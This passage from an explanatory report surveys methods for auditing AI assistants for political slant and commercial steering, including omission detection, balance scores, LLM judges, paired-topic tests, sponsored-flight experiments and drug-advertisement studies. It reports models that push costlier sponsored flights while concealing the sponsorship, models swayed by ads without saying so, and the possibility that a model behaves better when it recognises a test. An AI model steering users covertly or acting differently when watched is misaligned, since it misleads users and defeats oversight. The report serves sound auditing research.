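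5. To check an article, the software collects every sentence about the event from all outlets, keeps those that the model rates as very important, and removes those that the article also contains. The remaining sentences are its omissions.

A model given only the sentence rated 62% of examples correctly. Almost two thirds of the examples were labeled "very important", so giving every example that label would have worked about as well. With 100 words from a neutral article, accuracy rose to 85%. The best model, with 500 words, reached 90% accuracy and an F1 of 89%. A summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as a neutral article, which is useful when people can't agree on which source is neutral.

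Jaradat and colleagues then ran the procedure on 2,453 other events. The number of important statements an outlet left out correlated only weakly with ratings of its political bias (0.28 and 0.32, depending on who did the rating), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Left-wing outlets left out 15.1 important statements on average, right-wing outlets 8.9, and the two outlets in the centre 8.4. The count doesn't reflect which side a missing statement would have helped, so it can't be used to tell a one-sided article from a short one.

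The software can also report omissions that don't exist. If an outlet covers an event in two articles and the software groups one of them with a different event, everything in that article seems to be missing from the outlet's coverage. The software can fail to recognise a statement because the article words it differently. Another method, which treated a sentence as important if it resembled much of the other coverage, did worse than the trained models because crucial evidence may appear in only one article.

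Importance was also partly a matter of opinion. The researchers dropped examples on which fewer than 75% of annotators agreed. Even so, the best model's accuracy fell to 73% when it had to distinguish between "very important", "kind of important" and "not very important".

### Guessing why something is missing

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) added possible motives for omissions to the analysis. Its system, OmiGraph, takes a social media post and finds similar news from the previous three days. A language model compares the post with the news, lists what the post seems to have left out and suggests why. A neural network combines these notes with the features that an ordinary misinformation detector uses, then classifies the post as real or fake.

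The researchers tested OmiGraph on 6,483 English and 39,066 Chinese posts. Adding it to a standard detector raised the average F1 for real and fake posts from 71% to 75% in English and from 79% to 84% in Chinese. When they gave the language model no news and had it guess what was missing, the English score was still 73–74%. This is encouraging for auditors, who often have no parallel coverage to compare with an AI answer, although a guessed omission is weaker evidence than one they can look up.

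Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the omissions into eight types. Fake posts more often left out comparative figures and other people's viewpoints, while real ones more often simplified a complex issue.

OmiGraph can suggest a sinister motive for an innocent omission. One genuine post reported that a power company had inspected its lines in a district of Nanjing. The system flagged the post for not mentioning tight electricity supplies elsewhere in southern China, and suggested that the aim was to keep people from worrying about shortages. The language model's instructions probably encourage such errors, because they state that omissions "reflect intentional selective exclusion of information".

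The scores show that omissions help predict whether a post is fake, but they do not show that the system can identify one-sided posts whose statements are all true.

### A simple balance score

Once someone has listed the relevant facts, measuring balance takes only arithmetic. Suppose ten facts matter in the minimum wage case.

| For the rise | Against the rise |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay rose by 20% | Employers cut hours by 15% |
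| Fewer workers quit | 12% of small businesses left |
| Fewer families needed food aid | Restaurant prices rose |
| Shop sales rose | Teenagers found fewer jobs |
| Fewer people took second jobs | The city's own wage bill rose |

An answer mentions the first four facts for the rise and only one against it, the departure of small businesses. Its balance score is

(for − against) / (for + against) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = +0.6.

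An even split would score 0, and an answer with only favourable facts would score +1.

Counting the facts treats a rise in restaurant prices as being as important as a cut in working hours. To account for importance, the auditor gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights of the facts mentioned on each side. Another measure, coverage, is the share of each side's total weight that the answer mentions. The table shows both measures when one fact has a weight of 5 and the other nine have a weight of 1.

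| Fact with a weight of 5 | Balance score | Coverage of the case for | Coverage of the case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all equal) | +0.60 | 80% | 20% |
| Hourly pay rose | +0.78 | 89% | 20% |
| Small businesses left | −0.11 | 80% | 56% |
| Employers cut hours | +0.60 | 80% | 11% |

Changing a single weight can turn a strong lean towards the rise into a slight lean against it. The last row shows a worse problem, which is that the balance score doesn't change when the shorter hours become the most important fact, because it uses only the facts that the answer mentions. Coverage of the case against the rise falls from 20% to 11%, so coverage is the better measure of omission.

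Someone has to choose the weights. The student in the laptop example largely did this by asking for a machine that will last four years. A voter who asks about the minimum wage may give no such condition, and a low-paid worker and a shop owner could reasonably choose different weights. If the operator chose them, it could make its own answers look fair. The way facts are listed also affects the score, since splitting one fact into two doubles its influence. An auditor can at least publish the list and report the score under several sets of weights to show how much the result depends on them.

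### Readers as judges

Readers can judge slant without a written list, because they have their own expectations of what an answer should include. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by xAI's, while the average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

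One answer argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and readers saw it as left-leaning. They may have been reacting to the omissions, the recommendation itself, or both.

Perceived slant depends on the reader's own politics. Menzner and Leidner cite a 2018 survey in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. But 41% of left-wing respondents thought it leaned right, and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left. Hall and colleagues' finding is more persuasive than a simple average because both parties perceived a lean in the same direction.

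Readers can't notice that an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, so perceived slant is a poor measure of some of the most harmful omissions.

### Language models with a rubric

An LLM judge costs much less than a survey. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, which approach each of 100 topics from five political angles. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers using a rubric, or written scoring guide, that covers five faults:

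- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The fourth fault, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, is the closest to selection and omission. An answer with none of the other faults can still leave out one side of an issue.

Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0, so a small positive score doesn't prove that an answer is slanted.

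OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This estimate is of little use for judging answers to political questions, because those are a small part of what people ask. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the grader's ratings match people's, and the grader was one of the models being tested.

Fu and colleagues adapted this approach to test 13 models. They asked each model for an opinion on the invented news events, and three LLM judges voted on whether the answer had any of four kinds of bias. The judges could see the evidence for both sides of each event, so they had something to compare the answers against.

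The judges found that 9% of answers omitted one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's when the models knew nothing about the user, compared with 28% when the user had stated an opinion. The share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. But the judges found loaded or uneven wording in most answers even when the models knew nothing about the user. Asking for an opinion may have encouraged such wording, but a check that flags most ordinary answers is little help in finding steered ones.

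In one of the invented events, stricter air quality rules precede a 22% rise in renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. The user belongs to a conservative group and complains about the costs. Llama 3.3's answer discusses the burden on small businesses but never mentions the renewable projects. This omission is easy to verify because the event contains only two main facts. The judges also gave the answer a political score of +8.5, on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). That seems high for an answer that suggests a compromise between the environment and local economies.

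LLM judges may have political biases of their own. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Fu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring how much an answer's slant changes when the user reveals something, instead of measuring the slant itself. This works if the judges' bias is the same in both cases, which Fu and colleagues assume.

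### Counting arguments and comparing words

A simpler approach is to record which side's arguments appear in an answer. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which The Washington Post did this. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and arguments from both sides in the other 57%.

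*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, published on the forum LessWrong, shows how much such results depend on the set-up. It repeats the Post's test, which limited answers to 30 words and asked for simple language, and removes these conditions step by step. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
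| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, a question about conquering new territories for resources. A 30-word answer has little room to present a second side, so the Post's test partly measured the effect of its word limit.

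An answer can include both sides and still favor one. When the author had the same GPT-5.5 answers scored more strictly, 72.6% showed some preference for the left, although only 15.8% omitted the right's arguments entirely. A commenter on the post points out that a model could always mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy every time. The shop's laptop reply would pass a test that only checks whether both sides appear, since it mentions good points of both machines.

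Wording measures ignore the arguments and compare vocabulary. Rozado, in a blog post on political bias in language models, compared models' policy recommendations with the language of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress. Democrats more often use terms such as "gun violence", for example, and Republicans terms such as "illegal immigration". The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts use terms in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ. Its formula is

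H(average of the two) − average of H(first) and H(second),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the uses are spread across the terms.

Suppose one party uses the first of two rival terms 80% of the time, the other party uses it 20% of the time, and a model uses it 60% of the time. The model's divergence is about 0.035 from the first party and 0.125 from the second, so its wording is closer to the first party's. This measure can detect framing across thousands of answers, but an answer that used neutral words and left out the shorter working hours would look unbiased.

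### How well do the judges agree?

Judges agree closely on which arguments an answer contains. They agree less on how far it has moved politically.

| Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the Post's own labels | Which side's arguments appear | 178 of 180 answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Which side's arguments appear | 85–94% |
| Three LLM judges, in pairs | Political lean, with no user information | Correlation of at least 0.91 |
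| The same three, in pairs | Change in lean when the user gives an identity and an opinion | Correlation of 0.38–0.76 |
| The three judges' average and three people's average | Political lean, with an identity and an opinion | Correlation of 0.63 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 disagreed mostly about answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little weight, which Fable sometimes counted as covering both sides. The correlation of 0.63 between the judges' scores and people's ratings means the scores account for about 40% of the variation in the ratings. This correlation comes from only 100 answers, which Fu and colleagues chose from the condition where their judges agreed least. It also concerns overall lean, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with the judges about what an answer omitted.

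High agreement between LLM judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they may all be making the same mistake. The results of Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that LLM judges tend to see neutral text as left-leaning.

### Balance is not accuracy

The main objection to measuring balance is that the evidence itself may be lopsided. Suppose nine of ten equally important facts favour one side. An answer that gives all ten has a balance score of +0.8, while an answer that gives one from each side gets a perfect 0 but is far more misleading. The LessWrong post raises this objection to the Post's test, arguing that ample evidence shows tariffs tend to be harmful, so an answer that reports this evidence may look left-leaning because many Republicans now support tariffs.

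One reply is to require balance only on open questions. OpenAI penalises asymmetric coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but the grader in its test has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The LessWrong author's 30% threshold is more transparent, but it is based on public opinion, and 30% of a party can easily hold a false belief.

Coverage is a better measure for factual questions. The answer with all ten facts covers 100% of both sides, while the answer with two covers 11% of the stronger case and 100% of the weaker one. An answer can therefore favour one side without being slanted, if it reflects the evidence. Measuring coverage still requires judgement, because an operator could claim that the evidence favours its own product, but the dispute is then about a list of facts that other people can check.

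Evidence can't settle every question, though. Two people may agree on whether the death penalty deters crime and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone. Perceived slant is more useful here, especially when people on both sides see the same lean. Hall, who tells Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", accepts that perceived slant doesn't measure accuracy, since an answer can seem neutral and be wrong.

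Trying to reduce perceived slant could make some answers less accurate. When Hall and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Those answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, which suits a question about the death penalty but would exaggerate the doubt about a well-established fact. The researchers plan to test questions with clear factual answers next, and Hall suspects that readers may see even a plainly factual tone as biased.

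## What do paired and repeated questions reveal that one answer cannot?

Judging a single answer for slant requires an outside standard, such as a list of the relevant facts. A second answer from the same assistant can serve as that standard. The shop's assistant recommended the Corvo because the student would carry it to lectures. An investigator could ask again with the two laptops' specifications swapped in the question, so that the Aldern is the light one and the Corvo has the extra memory. If the assistant still recommends the Corvo, now because a laptop has to last four years, each argument is reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the assistant chose the Corvo for its brand and found the reason afterwards.

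The result from one pair could be a coincidence. Suppose the investigator asks 20 such questions and tosses a coin each time to decide which brand gets which specifications. If the name makes no difference, each brand should win about half the time, and the chance that either wins 16 or more is about 1.2%. Sixteen recommendations for the Corvo would be good evidence that the name matters, even if all 16 answers give accurate facts and a sensible reason.

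### Matched political topics

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, use the same principle to look for political slant. They paired 50 topics associated with the American left with counterparts associated with the right, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked models to argue that each topic is good, bad, right or wrong, using the same requests for both topics in a pair. They worded each of these four requests in five ways, which gives 1,000 pairs of questions.

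In one example, they asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity and an attack on Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from covering up abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion and criticised only particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer would look normal alone, because the first could come from an assistant that does what users ask and the second from one that is careful about religion.

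An LLM judge compares the two answers, using a list of 38 techniques in seven categories as a guide.

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Stressing a policy's costs and ignoring its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying a point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing that one politician "stated" something and another "claimed" it |
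| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "mistakes were made" to avoid naming who made them |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Calling one source respected and another partisan |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to an opponent's similar fault |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding strong proof from one side only |

Honest writers use many of these techniques too. One of the 38 is to follow a point with "but" and a second point that weakens it, which happens in most balanced articles. A judge that counted techniques in single answers would therefore flag almost every answer. The paired test instead measures whether a model uses them more on one side than the other.

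### Why each score needs the other

Phan and colleagues report two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures even framing. The judge reads both answers in a pair together and decides whether they treat the two topics with no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Helpfulness Consistency measures even helpfulness. The judge reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Both scores are averages expressed as percentages, and higher is better.

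A model can score well on even framing by hedging about everything. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, had the highest even-framing score of the six Claude models in the study, at 48.6%, but scored only 24.4% for helpfulness. Enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants can also earn a model a good helpfulness score. The helpfulness judge never sees the two answers side by side, so it can't detect that the model praised one topic warmly and the other grudgingly.

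Phan and colleagues expect such an obedient model to do badly on even framing, because each of its answers is manipulative in the direction the user asked for. But two equally one-sided essays can be consistent with each other, so an obedient model can still score well. When the request was to "argue" a position, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for even framing, the best framing score of any model on that wording.

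The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is also slightly misleading, because the score is an average. A model that was fully helpful to the left and half as helpful to the right would score 75%, the same as one that was 75% helpful to both, so the framing judge would have to detect the difference.

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 shows that reporting only one score can mislead. Anthropic publishes the instructions on political even-handedness that it gives Claude on its website. Adding them raised the framing score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed.

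### Training a model to be consistent

The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts to treat both sides alike. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a political position was, and they rewarded the model for answering directly.

The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. A judge placed the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between them, and the reward was

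(points for balance) × (points for helpfulness).

For balance, an answer at the midpoint earned 4 points, a slight lean earned 2 and a full lean earned 1. For helpfulness, a helpful answer earned 3 points, fence-sitting earned 1 and a broken answer earned 0. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced, helpful answer scored 12, balanced fence-sitting scored 4 and a helpful but fully one-sided answer scored 3.

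| Model | Even framing | Even helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model beat every other model on both scores. Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from practice on similar questions, since "Tell me how good X is" appears in both the training and the test. But the model improved on all five wordings, and its even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98% on a separate set of political requests from Anthropic.

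The training also depends on where Gemini put the two ends of the scale. If its right-wing answers were milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would lean left, and the model would learn to treat that lean as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this in the models that could have written the reference answers. More than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were hard or impossible to tell apart, compared with 2.4% of Gemini's.

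The framing score's main weakness for an auditor is that it measures how much two answers differ, not which side benefits. Grok 4.3's 25.2% could come from consistently favouring one side or from careless writing that favours each side about equally often. An agenda should produce differences that mostly favour the same side, like the 16 recommendations for the Corvo.

### A test that nearly everyone passes

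Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar test with much higher scores. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The two requests in a pair take opposing sides of the same topic, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

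Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The company was grading its own products with its own model, although two competitors scored slightly higher. The Claude models also had their usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Two further measures are how often a model refuses and how often it mentions opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of answers, more than any other model. A high rate doesn't necessarily show fairness, because a model could mention opposing views only when it argues for one side.

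When Phan and colleagues ran newer models on Anthropic's requests, GPT-5.5 scored 90%, compared with 38% on their own measure of framing. The five large models given both tests ranked in nearly the same order for even-handedness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Grok 4.3 last, but the tests gave different estimates of how much bias there is.

The gap probably comes from how much each test counts as bias. Anthropic points out that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass, since word choice varies even between balanced answers. With 38 techniques to look for, a judge can nearly always find some difference. A useful check would be to have the judge compare two answers to the same question. If such pairs also scored 40%, a score of 40% on opposing topics would not be evidence of political bias.

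### Disputed judges and disputed counterparts

Both tests depend on LLM judges. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which only one answer called the issue complex, or in which one side got clearly better arguments and evidence, while Claude marked these pairs as uneven. This disagreement affected Llama 4's score most.

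Phan and colleagues had four models judge the same answers. The trained model had the best average under all four, but its framing score ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge to 61.5% with GPT-5.5. The order of the other models also changed. Among six large models, GPT-5.5 ranked first by average when it was the judge and fourth when Gemini 3.1 Pro was, although the leaders' averages were close.

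More basically, people disagree about which topics are counterparts. The list pairs empathy with logic, Karl Marx with Adam Smith, Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel, and Black Lives Matter with All Lives Matter. Supporters of either side might object to several of these. The pairing of systemic racism with rugged individualism is especially doubtful, because many people on the left believe that systemic racism exists but don't think it is good. A model that argued for rugged individualism but declined to argue that systemic racism is good would lose points, even though its refusal would not favour either side.

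Anthropic pairs opposing requests about one topic, which avoids much of this. But the arguments on the two sides may still differ in strength, and an honest model would then write two unequal answers. Commercial tests can avoid the problem altogether, because an investigator can randomly choose which product is sponsored.

### Sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues encouraged 23 models to favour sponsoring airlines but left them free to recommend others. The software picked the sponsors at random for each question. Although the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

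A second experiment is closer to hidden persuasion. The user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether and how the model described a sponsored alternative. Because sponsors were chosen at random, a neutral assistant should present the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time, and less often given its higher price. Among answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast presented it as better in about 95%, and Qwen-3 Next in about 66%.

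Grok's result is the stronger evidence because Grok mentioned the sponsored flight every time. One version of Qwen mentioned it in fewer than half of its answers, and may have done so mainly when there was something good to write about the flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers in any of these answers, so a fact-checker would have passed them all. On average, the models left out the sponsored flight's price in 21% of the answers that mentioned the flight, and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%. A reader could notice that the price was missing but would have no reason to suspect that the flight was sponsored. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which hardly promoted the flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

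*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten newer open models and two of the original ones. The open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 47% of answers, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4o. The general finding therefore holds for models that Wu and colleagues did not test.

### A drug advertisement before the question

The clearest comparison changes only whether an advertisement is present. In *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Some prompts contained only the case and the treatment options, while others began with a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*,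 reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The study covered 258,559 answers.

The advertised drug was often a sound choice, and the advertisement did not clearly make models recommend unsupported supplements or obviously inferior drugs. It mostly changed which of several acceptable treatments they picked, so a doctor checking one answer would find nothing wrong with it.

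The figures also show that one answer can prove little. If the advertisement never stopped a model from recommending the drug, about three in four recommendations for it (35 of every 47.6) would have happened anyway. The choice of drug alone doesn't distinguish these from the quarter that the advertisement caused.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports that the models chose from four drugs and that the advertisement described its product without asking for a recommendation. All three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's by 3 to 18, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear change. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% of answers to 100%.

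When the models explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of answers. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. This difference could reflect copying, or it could arise because anyone defending a drug would use its best arguments. A fairer comparison would be with answers that chose the same drug without having seen the advertisement.

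The experiment placed one advertisement directly in each prompt, which may not be how companies will show advertisements to chatbot users. The researchers also didn't measure whether the changed recommendations affect what doctors prescribe or what happens to patients. The experiment is still strong evidence that promotional text can influence a model that hasn't been instructed to promote anything.

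### How many answers does an auditor need?

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an auditor needs enough of them to tell steering from chance. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a brand in 20% of answers, and an agenda raises this to 40%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of answers they need in each group is

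n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²,

where p and q are the two rates and m is the average of the two. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

| Rate without the agenda | Rate with it | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,094 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,510 |

In the last row, the operator steers answers to only one question in ten. The 20-point rise then averages 2 points across all questions, and the auditor needs about 80 times as many answers as in the first row.

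An auditor can detect steering with far fewer answers by analysing each topic separately. Suppose the questions cover ten topics and the operator steers only one of them. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the auditor should use a stricter significance level of 0.5% for each. Finding the 20-point rise then takes about 139 answers per group for each topic, or 1,390 per group across all ten, roughly a fifth of 6,510. This works only if the auditor's topics match the operator's. An auditor who groups all electronics together could still miss an operator that steers only questions about cheap laptops for students.

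Wu and colleagues collected 100 answers for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. By the same formula, that is enough to detect differences of about 20 points, but not 5.

An unreliable judge makes the task moderately harder. Suppose an agenda raises the share of slanted answers from 20% to 40%, and the judge catches 73% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. GPT-5.4 had these rates when Srivastav and colleagues gave it no category to look for. The share of flagged answers rises from 22.6% to 35.2%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 202 answers per group, compared with 82 if the judge made no errors.

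When two groups of answers are compared, false alarms occur in both and largely cancel out. An auditor can therefore use a judge too weak to identify individual steered answers and still show that the assistant is steered. The errors cancel only if the judge is equally likely to make them in both groups. If the groups cover different topics, a judge that misclassifies neutral text as left-leaning may make more errors in one group than in the other.

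The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If an assistant gives nearly the same reply every time, 82 replies to one question provide little more evidence than one. Answers to 82 different questions would be better evidence of a general lean.

### When there is no clean version

The drug researchers could remove the advertisement, but an investigator studying the shop's assistant can't remove the shop's instruction. The investigator can still swap the laptops' specifications, but this can show only whether the assistant favours the Corvo, not why.

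Models can favour a brand even when no one has instructed them to. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe. If the Corvo is a famous brand, the shop could truthfully reply that its assistant had learned in training to prefer it.

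Older answers might serve as the clean version if someone saved them before the shop introduced its instruction. But the underlying model may also have changed since. Maier and colleagues got a lower rate of sponsored recommendations from GPT-4o than they had expected based on the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI had updated the model. An auditor who saw a similar change in the shop's assistant would have to work out whether the model or the instruction had caused it.

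### Steering that only some users see

An assistant may also steer some users and not others. In the test by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight 62 percentage points more often to users who seemed well off, while the gap for Claude 4.5 Opus was 2 points. Maier and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all ten open models, although statistically significant in only three. An auditor who wrote every question as a user on a low income would have underestimated the steering.

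The remedy is to vary the user as well as the question, but the number of answers needed grows quickly. Five yes-or-no traits, such as whether the user is anxious or short of money, give 32 kinds of user. Testing each kind for a 20-point rise would take 32 × 164 = 5,248 answers, and allowing for the extra false alarms from running 32 tests would take more.

Some differences appear only in longer conversations, but the tests by Anthropic and by Phan and colleagues use conversations with one question and one answer. Phan and colleagues note that a user may reveal a political opinion while discussing something else, and the model may become less helpful many messages later. A test for this would have to repeat the whole conversation with a different opinion, and the two versions would soon diverge for reasons unrelated to that opinion.

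### How the questions are built

Paired tests often use templates because a template keeps everything except the topic the same. To test whether templates affect the results, Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared templated questions on six political topics with questions on the same topics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real ones. The two kinds gave consistently different estimates of the same model's political position. The difference was clearest when the questions were meant to come from a neutral user. In those cases, templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the words that filled the blank.

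Templates can also produce positions that hardly anyone holds. An earlier benchmark included the claim that "climate change is good", which misrepresents the debate because few opponents of climate policy believe it.

Templated questions are also easier to recognise as tests. Chalkidis asked people and language models to rank a templated, a real and a model-written question by how likely a person was to have typed them. People ranked the templated question first 24.7% of the time and the real one first 39.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 39.5% for language models. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does with customers, although the study doesn't establish this.

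Small changes in a prompt template's wording can greatly change a model's score. In the test by Phan and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for even framing when asked to "argue" a position, but 18.0% when asked to "tell me how good" something is. Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness ranged from 38.4% to 89.6% across the five wordings. An auditor who used only one wording could have reached very different conclusions about these models, depending on which one they chose.

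The test software can also distort the results. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment from its published description, they limited the judge's output to 64 tokens. The judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the measured sponsored recommendation rate was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected. Another early version let the judge read the assistant's private reasoning, which quoted the list of sponsors from the system prompt. The judge counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%.

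Even after these repairs, the choice of judge made a large difference, although which of two flights a reply recommends should be one of the easier things to judge. On the same 1,000 replies, the share recommending the sponsored flight was 47% according to GPT-4o, 65% according to gpt-oss-120b and 71% according to GPT-4o mini. An auditor who used one judge for last year's answers and another for this year's could wrongly conclude that the AI had a new agenda when only the judge had changed.

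## What can be done when the text alone does not settle the matter?

An honest assistant could have written the shop's laptop reply, so preventing or proving this kind of steering requires information beyond the text or someone's cooperation. The main remedies differ in what information they require and who must cooperate.

| Remedy | What someone has to know | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
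| Keeping advertisements out of answers | Nothing about any particular answer | The provider |
| Warnings during the conversation | The assistant's goal and tactics | Whoever runs the assistant, unless a detector can infer them |
| A register of goals, or access to logs | The operator's instructions | The operator or the provider |
| A legal ban | The technique, its aim or effect, and the harm | A regulator that can demand records |
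| An ad blocker | Which words are advertising | Nobody |
| A second assistant | The facts that matter to the user | Nobody |

### Keeping advertisements out of the answer

If advertisers can't influence an answer, nobody has to search it for advertising. A banner below the answer, for example, is mostly just annoying. Erickson argues that if ads prove technically impossible to tell apart from ordinary recommendations, that may be a reason to keep them out of answers.

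ChatGPT's advertisements follow this model. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026 and by August had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled advertisement below a response. The company is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image.

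Another language model helps to choose the advertisement. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that it interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and serves the winner. The conversation therefore influences which advertisement appears, but OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's responses, because the two run on separate systems and advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" responses. By default, ChatGPT can't see the advertisement below its answer.

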